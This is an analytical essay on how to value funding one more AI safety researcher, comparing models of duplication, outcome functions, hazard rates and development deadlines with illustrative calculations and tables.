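The number of projects, M, depends partly on the researchers. If someone's new research directions expand the list from 1,000 projects to 2,000, one more researcher on top of the 600 adds 0.74 of a project instead of 0.55. Starting from a list of 1,000, each new project raises the number that get done by about 0.12, because it draws some people away from duplicated work. Someone who spends a year finding ten good new projects, and completes none of them, adds about 1.2 projects, more than twice as much as someone who picks from the existing list.

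Coordination has the same effect as a longer list. If each of the 600 researchers knew what the others were doing and avoided it, they would complete 600 different projects, and the next researcher would add one full project.

Publication helps people coordinate without a central plan, and a change in US patent law let researchers measure this effect. Starting in November 2000, the patent office by default published applications 18 months after filing rather than when it granted the patent. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often examiners later rejected other people's claims because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious. Earlier publication reduced such duplicate claims by 2.9 to 14.3 percent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, found that after the change,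 overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between distantly related ones. Inventors seem to have used the information both to avoid repeating work and to borrow ideas from more distant inventions.

Openness can also reduce the variety of approaches. *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes an experiment in which 733 people had two weeks to write a program for a problem in biology. In one group, everyone could see and reuse each solution as soon as someone submitted it. In another, solutions stayed hidden until the end. The open group tried 19 approaches and reached a top score of 100. The closed group tried 27 and reached 71, although more of its members took part and they worked longer hours. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once and warn that openness will not always produce the better result. If the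 open group had settled on a poor method early, the closed group might have scored higher because it tried more approaches.

### Secrecy between laboratories

Capabilities researchers at rival companies have strong commercial reasons to hide their results, so they probably repeat one another's work. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each employ 6,000 of the 30,000 capabilities researchers, and that each company assigns every researcher a different project from the same list of 30,000. If the companies choose independently and at random, the chance that none of them chooses a given project is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. Together they complete about 20,200 different projects, so a third of the workforce is repeating others' work. If the 1,000 safety researchers avoided all repetition, they would complete about one project for every twenty different capabilities projects, even though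 the headcount ratio is one to thirty.

Secrecy about safety work wastes effort in the same way, and it can also leave a known danger in place. A laboratory that finds a flaw in a common safety test and keeps quiet protects only its own models. Other laboratories must find the flaw themselves or keep relying on the test. Researchers outside the companies may spend years on a problem that one company has already solved. Some work would need repeating even if every company shared its results, because a method that works on one company's models may fail on another's.

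A company usually loses less by publishing a safety result than a capabilities result, unless the safety result also helps rivals build better products. But it may still withhold the safety result. Lück and colleagues compare inventors' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them could gain if everyone disclosed early, but each has little reason to disclose alone. The funder can partly avoid this problem by making prompt publication a condition of the grant. A researcher would then add more to the field than by doing the same work at a laboratory that kept the results to itself.

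## Choosing how safety and capability combine into an outcome

To value a hire, a funder needs to know how much the researcher would add to safety knowledge, after allowing for duplication, and how much that knowledge would improve the chance of a good outcome. The same discovery could avert a catastrophe or change nothing, depending on the circumstances. An outcome function gives the probability of a good outcome for given levels of safety knowledge and capability. The choice of function largely determines whether the value of an extra safety researcher depends on the number of capabilities researchers.

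To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the number of safety researchers, S, and the number of capabilities researchers, C, in place of those levels, and ignores how long each field has to work. The marginal value of a safety researcher is then the derivative of the outcome function with respect to S. To see whether it depends on the capabilities workforce, we can keep S at 1,000, double C from 30,000 to 60,000, and compare the results. Nobody has measured any of these functions, so the figures are illustrative calculations, not published estimates. They are in chances per 100,000, so a value of 10 means that one more safety researcher raises the probability of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points.

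### A fixed but unknown amount of safety work

Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes a fixed but unknown amount of work, however capable the AI becomes. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models problems of this kind, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. Each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of work that solves it completely, and anything less achieves nothing. When people can't estimate D even to within a factor of ten, as is often the case, the essay suggests treating every order of magnitude in a plausible range as equally likely, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 10,000 and 100,000. This belief is called log-uniform because it is uniform in the logarithm of D.

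If the range runs from x to y, the chance that S researchers are enough is

ln(S/x) / ln(y/x)

These are the logarithmic returns of the earlier example, but here they come from ignorance about the difficulty and not from crowding. One more researcher adds

1 / (S × ln(y/x))

If the work could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researchers, 1,000 researchers have a 50 percent chance of being enough, and one more raises that chance by 10.9 in 100,000. Doubling the capabilities workforce, C, would not change this increase because C does not appear in the formula. The increase would halve if the safety workforce doubled.

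Two adjustments change the size of this figure, but it still doesn't depend on C. If the problem may be impossible to solve, the funder should multiply the figure by the probability that it can be solved. If D is an amount of knowledge, which grows with the number of researchers raised to the labor exponent λ, the marginal value is λ times as large. With the chess estimate of about 0.4 for λ, the figure falls from 10.9 to 4.3.

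The assumption fails when people know something definite about the difficulty. If any solution will require tests that alone occupy 5,000 researchers, the field faces a distant threshold of the kind described earlier, and the next researcher would achieve nothing on their own. But if 100,000 researchers could certainly solve the problem by brute force, there is a large probability that the number needed is 100,000, and returns near that number are much higher than the logarithm implies.

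Safety research also consists of many problems. In a companion essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a whole field can show logarithmic returns even in hindsight, when no uncertainty remains. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one year of work each, ten that take about 10 years each and ten that take about 100. The first ten take about 10 years in total, the next ten 100 and the last ten 1,000, so each tenfold increase in work solves about ten more problems. The argument requires that difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are not systematically more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest.

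Cotton-Barratt found that returns are roughly logarithmic whether researchers take the best problems first, take the easiest first or work on everything at once, so the pattern does not depend on choosing problems well. Returns departed most from it when researchers worked on everything at once. In a simulated field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, doubling the work done from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. The approximation is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field, and AI safety may well be near its beginning.

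### What neglectedness measures

A common rule for choosing between causes is to favor neglected problems when other things are equal, and it is based on logarithmic returns. Under this rule, the value of an extra researcher is the product of three factors. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share solved when resources rise by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources from adding one researcher, which is 1 divided by the number already working on the problem.

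*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability usually varies much less than the other factors. If doubling the resources spent on a problem gives a 10 percent chance of solving it, then with logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable. Most problems that people seriously consider fall between these extremes. If tractability is roughly constant, the value of the next researcher depends mainly on the problem's importance and on 1/S.

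Under the rule, how neglected safety research is depends only on how many people work on it, even if capabilities researchers outnumber them thirty to one. A field of 1,000 people tracking asteroids would be exactly as neglected as a field of 1,000 people working on AI safety, although asteroid tracking has no equivalent of capabilities researchers. Capabilities researchers can affect the result only by making a catastrophe more likely, which raises importance, or by making the safety problem harder, which lowers tractability.

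Critics distrust even the 1/S part for several reasons. One is that other funders may already know where money does the most good, and may have moved theirs until an extra researcher is worth the same in every field. If they have, and returns are logarithmic, a field with ten times as many people must be ten times as important or tractable, and a newcomer achieves no more in the smaller field. The 1/S rule works better when a field is small for reasons unrelated to its merits, for example because most funders don't care about the people it would help.

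A field may also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of teleportation, which physicists ignore because they don't know how to approach it. A commenter on the essay estimated that about 20 alignment researchers had worked for five years, or 100,000 hours, without agreeing on a solution, and took this as evidence that the problem is unusually hard. Another reply described logarithmic returns as a starting assumption that people should drop once they learn how a problem works. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have brought a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

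### Safety that must keep pace with capability

If a more capable system takes more work to make safe, the safety problem gets harder as capabilities advance. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) presents a simple model of this. It uses the older term "friendly AI" for an AI whose values humans would favor, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for one that can do every intellectual task a human can. In the model, a certain amount of research remains before someone can build an AGI, and another amount before anyone knows how to make it friendly. The AGI will be friendly if the world finishes the safety research first, and unfriendly otherwise.

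Gooen and Shovelain define the friendliness ratio as the remaining safety research divided by the remaining capabilities research. If 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capabilities research remain, the ratio is 10, and the world must produce safety research ten times as fast as capabilities research from now on. Suppose each researcher in the running example produces one unit a year in their own field. Safety research will then finish first only if the ratio is below 1/30. Gooen and Shovelain thought the ratio was probably above 1, and found their own numbers "a bit depressing".

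They also applied the model to single projects. A project's leakage ratio is the amount of capabilities research it produces for each unit of safety research. When the friendliness ratio is 10, a project does good only if its leakage ratio is below 0.1. In their example, a mathematics paper with a leakage ratio of 0.09 meets this condition, but a simulation of a rat with a ratio of 0.17 does not, even though it produces about six times as much safety research as capabilities research.

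A later forum post put the condition for success as

S > C/k

where k is the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher can offset. Its test for a project is much easier to pass. A project does good if its own ratio of safety to capabilities work is better than the rest of the world's. If the world puts only 3 percent of its effort into safety, close to the 3.2 percent in the running example, a project that is half safety and half capabilities easily passes. Such a person would raise S/C by 48 percent as much as someone who worked only on safety. Someone who produced 30 units of capabilities research for each unit of safety research would just break even. The post concluded that typical safety researchers should worry a little less about helping capabilities and a little more about how much they contribute to safety.

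The two tests can disagree. Suppose k is 10, so that 30,000 capabilities researchers require 3,000 safety researchers, and the world has only 1,000. A project adds the equivalent of one safety researcher and 20 capabilities researchers. Its ratio of one to twenty is better than the world's one to thirty, so it passes the forum post's test. But it raises the number of safety researchers required by two and the supply by one, so the shortfall grows from 2,000 to 2,001. It therefore fails Gooen and Shovelain's test, which requires a ratio better than one to ten. A commenter on the forum post had the same worry, that a participant who does somewhat less harm than average is still not doing good if the average participant does a lot of harm.

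Which test fits depends on whether k is known. If k is uncertain, the project raises the chance that S exceeds C/k, because it raises S/C. If k is known to be 10, the project cannot bring success by itself, and it leaves later safety researchers with a larger shortfall to make up. A reply to the post proposed a stricter test, in which the safety share of a project's work should exceed the world's average share over the whole period, with most weight on the scenarios in which the work is most likely to matter. If a world that barely succeeds ends up putting a fifth of its total effort into safety, a project would have to be more than a fifth safety work.

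The break-even calculation shows that whenever the outcome depends only on S/C, adding one safety researcher does as much good as removing C/S capabilities researchers, or 30 in the running example. The funder can therefore use the headcount ratio to compare adding safety researchers with removing capabilities researchers, but not to estimate how much good either would do.

### How beliefs about the required ratio change the answer

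If the funder knew k, one more safety researcher would usually add nothing, because the world would be either well past the threshold or well short of it. But the funder is uncertain about k, so the hire can raise the chance of success, which is the probability that k is greater than C/S. The size of the increase depends on which values of k the funder considers likely.

Log-uniform beliefs about k make the chance of success linear in the logarithm of S/C. The forum post assumed log-uniform beliefs but mistakenly concluded that the chance rises linearly with S/C itself. Log-uniform beliefs about how much capability a dangerous system needs don't support that conclusion either, because the required safety work rises in proportion and the ratio stays the same. Suppose every order of magnitude of k between 0.3 and 3,000 is equally likely. The chance of success is then 50 percent with 30,000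 capabilities researchers and 42 percent with 60,000. But ln(S/C) equals ln(S) − ln(C), so a larger C lowers the whole curve without changing its slope in S. The next safety researcher raises the chance by 10.9 in 100,000 in both cases, as when the difficulty was fixed.

The linear result requires a different belief, that the number of safety researchers needed per capabilities researcher (1/k) is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one fifteenth. The chance of success is then 15 × S/C, or 50 percent. The next safety researcher adds 15/C to that chance, which is 50 in 100,000, or 25 in 100,000 if C doubles.

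Now suppose every value of k between zero and 120 is equally likely. The chance of success is 1 − C/(120 × S), or 75 percent, and the next safety researcher adds C/(120 × S²). This is 25 per 100,000, and it doubles to 50 when C doubles. More capabilities researchers therefore raise the value of an extra safety researcher if all values of k are equally likely, but lower it if all values of 1/k are, although the two assumptions sound equally modest. Log-uniform beliefs avoid this problem, because a log-uniform belief about k is also log-uniform about 1/k. They are the more natural choice for someone with no idea what ratio the world needs.

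Most people have some idea of how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher can offset. Suppose a pessimist's best guess is 10 and an optimist's is 100. Each person's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3.

| | Chance of success, C = 30,000 | Value of the next safety researcher, C = 30,000 | Chance of success, C = 60,000 | Value of the next safety researcher, C = 60,000 |
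|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (best guess for k: 10) | 16% | 22.0 | 5% | 9.6 |
| Optimist (best guess for k: 100) | 86% | 19.9 | 68% | 32.6 |

An extra safety researcher matters most when the outcome is most uncertain. More capabilities work makes the outcome less certain for the optimist, who expects success, and more certain for the pessimist, who already expects failure. The two could therefore agree on how many people work on safety and capabilities, and on the condition for success, and still disagree about whether a hiring boom at the AI companies makes the grant more valuable.

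### Success as a share of effort

Economists often model a contest by giving each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. For the two fields, this makes the chance of a good outcome

S / (S + C)

or 3.2 percent in the running example. The next safety researcher adds C/(S + C)², which is 3.1 per 100,000. When C doubles, this falls to 1.6. It would rise with C if safety researchers were in the majority. With 10,000 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, doubling C raises the value from 0.8 to 1.4.

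This formula assumes that one safety researcher offsets exactly one capabilities researcher, and there is no evidence for that. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* uses a more flexible version for developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. Adapted to numbers of researchers, it makes the odds of avoiding disaster

A × S^α × C^(−θ)

The odds are the chance of avoiding disaster divided by the chance of disaster. A sets how productive safety work is, α sets how strongly the odds respond to it, and θ sets how strongly capability counts against safety. When all three are 1, the result is the simple share of effort. If P is the chance of avoiding disaster, one more safety researcher adds

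α × P × (1 − P) / S

which is largest when P is 50 percent. Suppose that α and θ are 1 but A is 300, so that one safety researcher offsets 300 capabilities researchers. The chance of a good outcome is then 91 percent, and doubling C raises the value of the next safety researcher from 8.3 to 13.9 per 100,000. The headcount ratio is still one to thirty, yet the effect of more capabilities researchers is the opposite of what the simple formula implies.

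If θ is zero, C drops out. θ can even be negative, in which case greater capability comes with greater safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable.

The same ratio can also go with very different levels of risk. If α is 0.5 and θ is 1, doubling both fields leaves the ratio at one to thirty but multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71. The odds depend on the ratio alone only when α equals θ.

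Some models of AI races leave out the size of the capabilities field. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adopts a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each company chooses a level of safety, and the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's choice. Safety research that only a losing company uses then has no effect on that probability. If five companies are equally likely to win, research that all of them use is worth five times as much as equally good research that only one uses. Capabilities work matters indirectly, because companies can improve their chance of winning by cutting safety.

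### Objections to weighing one field against the other

A commenter on the forum post doubted that the race is symmetric, writing that 100 capabilities researchers could kill everyone before 10,000 safety researchers had found a plan to prevent it. The share formula gives those safety researchers a 99 percent chance of success. If the difficulty is fixed, with a log-uniform distribution between 10 and 100,000, their chance is 75 percent, no matter how few people work on capabilities. So the objection fits better with the assumption that success takes a fixed, possibly very large, amount of safety work than with any rule about ratios.

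The same commenter pointed out that safety research may result in a warning that something is too dangerous to do. Such a warning reduces risk only if developers stop, and they may carry on. In the formulas, S would then be the amount of safety work that developers use, which could be much smaller than the amount that safety researchers finish.

A reply to Gooen and Shovelain suggested that safety could turn into a capabilities problem. Researchers might find a method that would make an AI friendly given, for example, a powerful enough reinforcement learning system. Finding the method could take less work than building an AGI, and progress in capabilities would then help complete the safety work. Gooen answered that the model already covers this case, because the research needed to find the method and any extra capabilities it requires count as part of the remaining safety research.

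That keeps the model consistent, but it makes a headcount harder to interpret, because some of the 30,000 capabilities researchers would be finishing the safety work and might be creating danger at the same time. The commenter who raised the possibility expected a dangerous AGI to become feasible before a friendly one, so developers would have to keep the necessary capabilities secret for a while. Gooen doubted that anyone could keep them secret for long.

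Gooen also thought the model's most controversial assumption was the third, that whichever research finishes first settles the outcome. If people have years to study and correct an AGI after building it, there is no single moment at which S must exceed C/k.

### Risk as a hazard

Economists who study environmental disasters often describe danger as a hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the idea to AI. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard h, and the probability of catastrophe is

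1 − e^(−h)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an h of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. In Gan's model, the hazard comes partly from using dangerous systems and partly from training stronger ones. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

Define one unit of safety knowledge as the amount that divides the hazard by e, a cut of 63 percent. For a small addition to knowledge, the gain in the chance of a good outcome, per unit added, is

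h × e^(−h)

This value is 0.09 when the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, peaks at 0.37 when the risk is 63 percent, and then falls to 0.35 at 75 percent and 0.15 at 95 percent. It is small at low risk because there is little danger to remove, and at very high risk because the same proportional cut leaves so much hazard that a catastrophe remains likely.

To calculate the value of a hire from this, the funder must know how much one researcher reduces the hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units. Suppose the next researcher adds a thousandth of a unit, and doubling the capabilities workforce, C, doubles the hazard. If the risk starts at 10 percent, doubling C raises it to 19 percent, and the value of the next safety researcher rises from 9.5 to 17.1 per 100,000. If the risk starts at 75 percent,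 doubling C raises it to 94 percent, and the value falls from 34.7 to 17.3. The dividing line is a starting risk of 50 percent, where doubling C leaves the value unchanged.

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers low baseline risks, of up to 2 percent. In his formula, safety spending removes part of the risk, with diminishing returns, and no amount of spending removes the rest. The benefit of extra spending is proportional to the baseline risk, so it doubles if the risk rises from 1 to 2 percent. But if capabilities work adds only dangers that no safety research can remove, the benefit does not change.

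The hazard also need not rise in proportion to the number of capabilities researchers. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI makes consumption grow faster, and the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption. In another version, the hazard levels off at a limit. If the hazard responded to the number of capabilities researchers in either of these ways, a second 30,000 researchers would add less danger than the first 30,000. Near the limit, adding more would barely affect the value of safety work.

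They could also reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if the world already has a risky technology, stopping progress is not safe, and further progress can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. In another version of the paper, spending a constant share of output on safety holds risk constant only in the special case where growth of the whole economy has no effect on risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

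The hazard may depend on the gap between capability and safety rather than on their ratio. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that there is no danger while safety is level with capability or ahead of it. Once capability moves ahead, the hazard may jump, then rises more and more slowly as the gap widens. The hazard is the same when safety is at 10 and capability at 20 as when they are at 1,010 and 1,020, although the ratios are very different. Fudenberg and Koh let safety advance at a fixed speed, so they do not estimate the value of safety researchers. But if the hazard behaves as they assume, an extra step of safety progress removes less of it the further capability is ahead, unless that step closes the gap completely and so removes the initial jump as well.

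### Evidence that would help to choose

The most useful experiment would apply the same safety method, with the same resources, to increasingly capable models. If it worked equally well on all of them, the difficulty of making a model safe would seem not to depend on its capability, θ would be close to zero, and the funder could ignore the number of capabilities researchers. If the resources needed to reach a given level of safety rose in proportion to capability, a formula based on S/C would be more plausible. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites evidence that results on some safety benchmarks improve with computing power according to a power law. This evidence is relevant to α, but a funder needs an estimate of θ to know whether C matters.

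Records of smaller failures could help distinguish between the remaining forms. Under a threshold, failures would largely stop once developers had done enough safety work, whereas under the share formula they would decline gradually. Under the hazard form, a given safeguard would prevent the same percentage of incidents in weak models as in strong ones. Under Fudenberg and Koh's form, there would be no incidents until capability overtook safety. These tests assume that minor incidents resemble catastrophes, which is hard to check.

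The current level of risk matters as much as the form. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* quotes estimates that cover different periods: 75 percent in an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group; 25 percent from Samotsvety Forecasting for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100; and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. In the hazard calculation, doubling C raises the value of the next safety researcher from 4.9 to 9.3 per 100,000 if the current risk is 5 percent, but halves the value if the risk is 75 percent.

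The table gives the results for 1,000 safety researchers. The rows start from different levels of risk, so comparing the last two columns is more informative than comparing rows.

| Outcome function | Value of one more safety researcher | Chance of a good outcome, C = 30,000 | Value per 100,000, C = 30,000 | Value per 100,000, C = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difficulty, log-uniform from 10 to 100,000 | 1/(9.21 × S) | 50% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
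| S > C/k, with k log-uniform from 0.3 to 3,000 | 1/(9.21 × S) | 50% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| S > C/k, with 1/k uniform from 0 to 1/15 | 15/C | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| S > C/k, with k uniform from 0 to 120 | C/(120 × S²) | 75% | 25 | 50 |
| Share of effort, one safety researcher offsetting one capabilities researcher | C/(S + C)² | 3.2% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Share of effort, one safety researcher offsetting 300 | P × (1 − P)/S | 91% | 8.3 | 13.9 |
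| Hazard, starting at 10% risk | 0.001 × h × e^(−h) | 90% | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| Hazard, starting at 75% risk | 0.001 × h × e^(−h) | 25% | 34.7 | 17.3 |
| Hazard, starting at 95% risk | 0.001 × h × e^(−h) | 5% | 15.0 | 1.5 |

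## Accounting for the time that capabilities work leaves

The formulas in the previous section left out the deadline, the date by which safety researchers must know enough to make a dangerous system safe. Adding capabilities researchers brings that date closer, so the size of the capabilities field can directly change the value of an extra safety researcher.

### Safety knowledge at the deadline

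Write L_S for the number of safety researchers, L_C for the number of capabilities researchers and T for the years left until the deadline. Assume for now that staff numbers stay constant, that φ is zero in both fields, and that labor alone drives capabilities research. Safety research then adds the same amount of knowledge every year, so

safety knowledge at the deadline ∝ L_S^λ × T

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Capabilities research also advances at a steady rate, and the deadline comes when it has covered the remaining distance to a dangerous system. If its labor exponent is κ,

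T ∝ 1 / L_C^κ

Suppose κ is 0.5 and 30,000 capabilities researchers would reach the deadline in an illustrative 10 years. Then 60,000 would reach it in 7.1 years, so the 1,000 safety researchers would have produced 29 percent less knowledge by the deadline.

The 1,001st safety researcher, working until the deadline, would also find out 29 percent less. But the whole field would know less too, and under logarithmic returns the value of a discovery depends on how much it adds in proportion to what the field knows. One more researcher adds a proportion of

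(λ × L_S^(λ−1) × T) / (L_S^λ × T) = λ / L_S

The length of the window, T, cancels out of the proportional increase in knowledge from an extra researcher. If λ is 0.5, the extra researcher raises the field's knowledge by 0.05 percent, whether the window is 10 years or 7.1. If the knowledge needed for success is log-uniformly distributed over four orders of magnitude, this adds 5.4 in 100,000 to the chance of success in both cases. The shorter window lowers the chance of success by 3.8 percentage points, with or without the extra researcher.

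The researcher makes that contribution in fewer years, however, so each year is worth more. A researcher-year adds 0.54 in 100,000 in the longer window and 0.77 in the shorter one. A funder who pays by the year therefore gets 41 percent more for the money after the capabilities workforce doubles. In general,

value of one researcher-year ∝ λ × L_C^κ / L_S

If κ were 1, this would be proportional to the headcount ratio, L_C / L_S, which would then be a good guide to the value of a year of safety research. But κ is 1 only if twice as many capabilities researchers would take half as long. With a κ of 0.5, the ratio exaggerates the effect of capabilities hiring.

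Training time limits the gain from a shorter window. Suppose a recruit needs two years of training and the funder pays for those years. Cutting the window from 10 years to five raises the value of each paid year by 50 percent, but cutting it again to two and a half returns the value to its original level. In this model, shortening the window raises the value of each paid year only while the window is more than twice as long as the training. This limit doesn't apply to someone who can start useful work at once.

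These conclusions depend on logarithmic returns. If each unit of safety knowledge were worth the same no matter how much the field already had, a researcher-year would have the same value in both windows, and a researcher who stayed until the deadline would be worth less in the shorter window.

### Growing both fields at the same ratio

Suppose both fields grow tenfold, to 10,000 safety researchers and 300,000 capabilities researchers, so the ratio stays at one to thirty. The change in safety knowledge at the deadline depends on the two labor exponents.

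| Safety exponent λ | Capabilities exponent κ | Window, if it was 10 years | Safety knowledge at the deadline, compared with before | Growth in safety staff needed to keep it the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 years | 100% | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 years | 63% | 32-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 years | 158% | 4.6-fold |

If the exponents are equal, the larger safety field works faster by exactly enough to make up for the lost time. If the exponent is 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for capabilities, it learns less by the deadline than before. To learn as much, it would need about 32,000 people, or more than one for every ten capabilities researchers. The situation could therefore get worse even if the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers stayed constant.

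Nobody has measured either exponent well enough to say which row is closest to the truth. Safety research might have the lower exponent if much of it has to happen in sequence, but capabilities research might if rival companies duplicate each other's secret work.

Even when the exponents are equal, growth changes the value of the next hire. A safety researcher who stays until the deadline is worth a tenth as much in the larger world, because the field has ten times as many people. A researcher-year is worth 32 percent as much, because the window is also shorter and the researcher's total value is spread over fewer years.

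The results depend only partly on the assumption that φ is zero. With constant staff, the relationship between the number of capabilities researchers and T is the same for any φ. In a safety field that starts with very little knowledge, a φ of 0.5 would make knowledge at the deadline proportional to the square of L_S^λ × T. The 63 percent in the table would become 40 percent, but preventing the fall would still take 32 times as many staff.

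### What sets the pace of capabilities research

The assumption that labor alone drives capabilities is harder to defend. Developers can make a model more capable by using more computing power to train it, or by using that power more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the second method software progress, and measures it by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same capability. Software progress can come from better data as well as better algorithms.

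Software progress has been fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to figures that companies rarely publish.

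Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, so they may not set the pace of progress, and κ may not be high. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some improvements yield large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Getting the full benefit of such a technique requires funding for the larger run as well as a researcher to think of it.

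This may help explain why measured progress is slower in small experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

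A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labor includes work by AI systems. Doubling all labor while computing power stays the same would shorten the time needed for a given amount of software progress by 32 percent. Doubling only the human staff would shorten it by less.

If the exponent on capabilities staff is 0.2 instead of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers from 30,000 to 60,000 shortens the window from 10 years to 8.7, or by 13 percent instead of 29 percent. The value of a year of safety research then rises by 15 percent instead of 41 percent. The 0.2 is illustrative, but the calculation shows that capabilities headcount has a much smaller effect when other inputs also matter.

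Growth in computing power can shorten the window without any hiring. The scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so growth in computing power alone doubles research speed every year. A company with fixed computing power would need four times the staff to double its research speed if κ were 0.5, and 32 times the staff if κ were 0.2.

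Anthropic's recent acceleration is consistent with this. AP (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that the share falls below 50 percent after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to add. Neither attributes the acceleration mainly to hiring. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

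Headcount may still help forecast the deadline. Researchers and computing power make each other more useful, so a company that hires many people has a reason to buy more chips too. A doubling of capabilities staff may therefore be a sign that the deadline is much closer, even if the new staff themselves bring it only a little closer.

The deadline could also depend on safety research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If laboratories kept that commitment, an extra safety researcher would mainly shorten the wait for the necessary knowledge. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a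 limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, so a model could become more capable without passing the limit.

### Counting effort up to the deadline

The calculations so far have also kept the safety field at 1,000 people. If it grows by 21 percent a year, close to a published estimate of its recent growth, it will have about 2,600 people after five years. Its members will do about 8,400 researcher-years of work over that period, compared with 5,000 if the field did not grow.

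The funder should compare the new researcher's work with this total because the field's knowledge at the deadline will include the work of people who have not yet joined. For simplicity, this calculation counts every researcher-year equally. Under logarithmic returns, someone who works for all five years adds 5/8,400, or about 0.0006. Dividing one person by today's headcount gives 0.001, which is two thirds too high.

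Past work also counts toward the total if it is still useful. Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb is that the total effort so far in a field that has grown steadily is roughly its current annual effort divided by its growth rate. For the safety field, this is about 4,800 researcher-years. The total at the deadline is then 13,200, and the new researcher adds 0.0004.

If the field is growing, a researcher who stays until the deadline is worth more in a short window than in a long one, whereas the earlier result had them worth the same in both. In 10 years the growing field would supply about 30,000 researcher-years. Leaving out past work, someone who stayed for all 10 years would add 0.0003, about half as much as someone who stayed for all of the five-year window. Fewer recruits have time to join in the shorter window, so today's researchers do a larger share of the work. If capabilities hiring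 brings the deadline forward, it therefore raises the value of a safety researcher who starts now, even when that value is counted over the whole window.

Cotton-Barratt also notes that without the extra work, somebody else would usually solve the problem later. If 2,600 people are working on the problem when the solution comes, one extra researcher-year today brings it forward by 1/2,600 of a year, or about three and a half hours. Even a few hours are worth something for a problem such as nuclear fusion, where a solution would bring benefits every year from then on. Cotton-Barratt estimated that an extra dollar of fusion research might bring society $22 in benefits.

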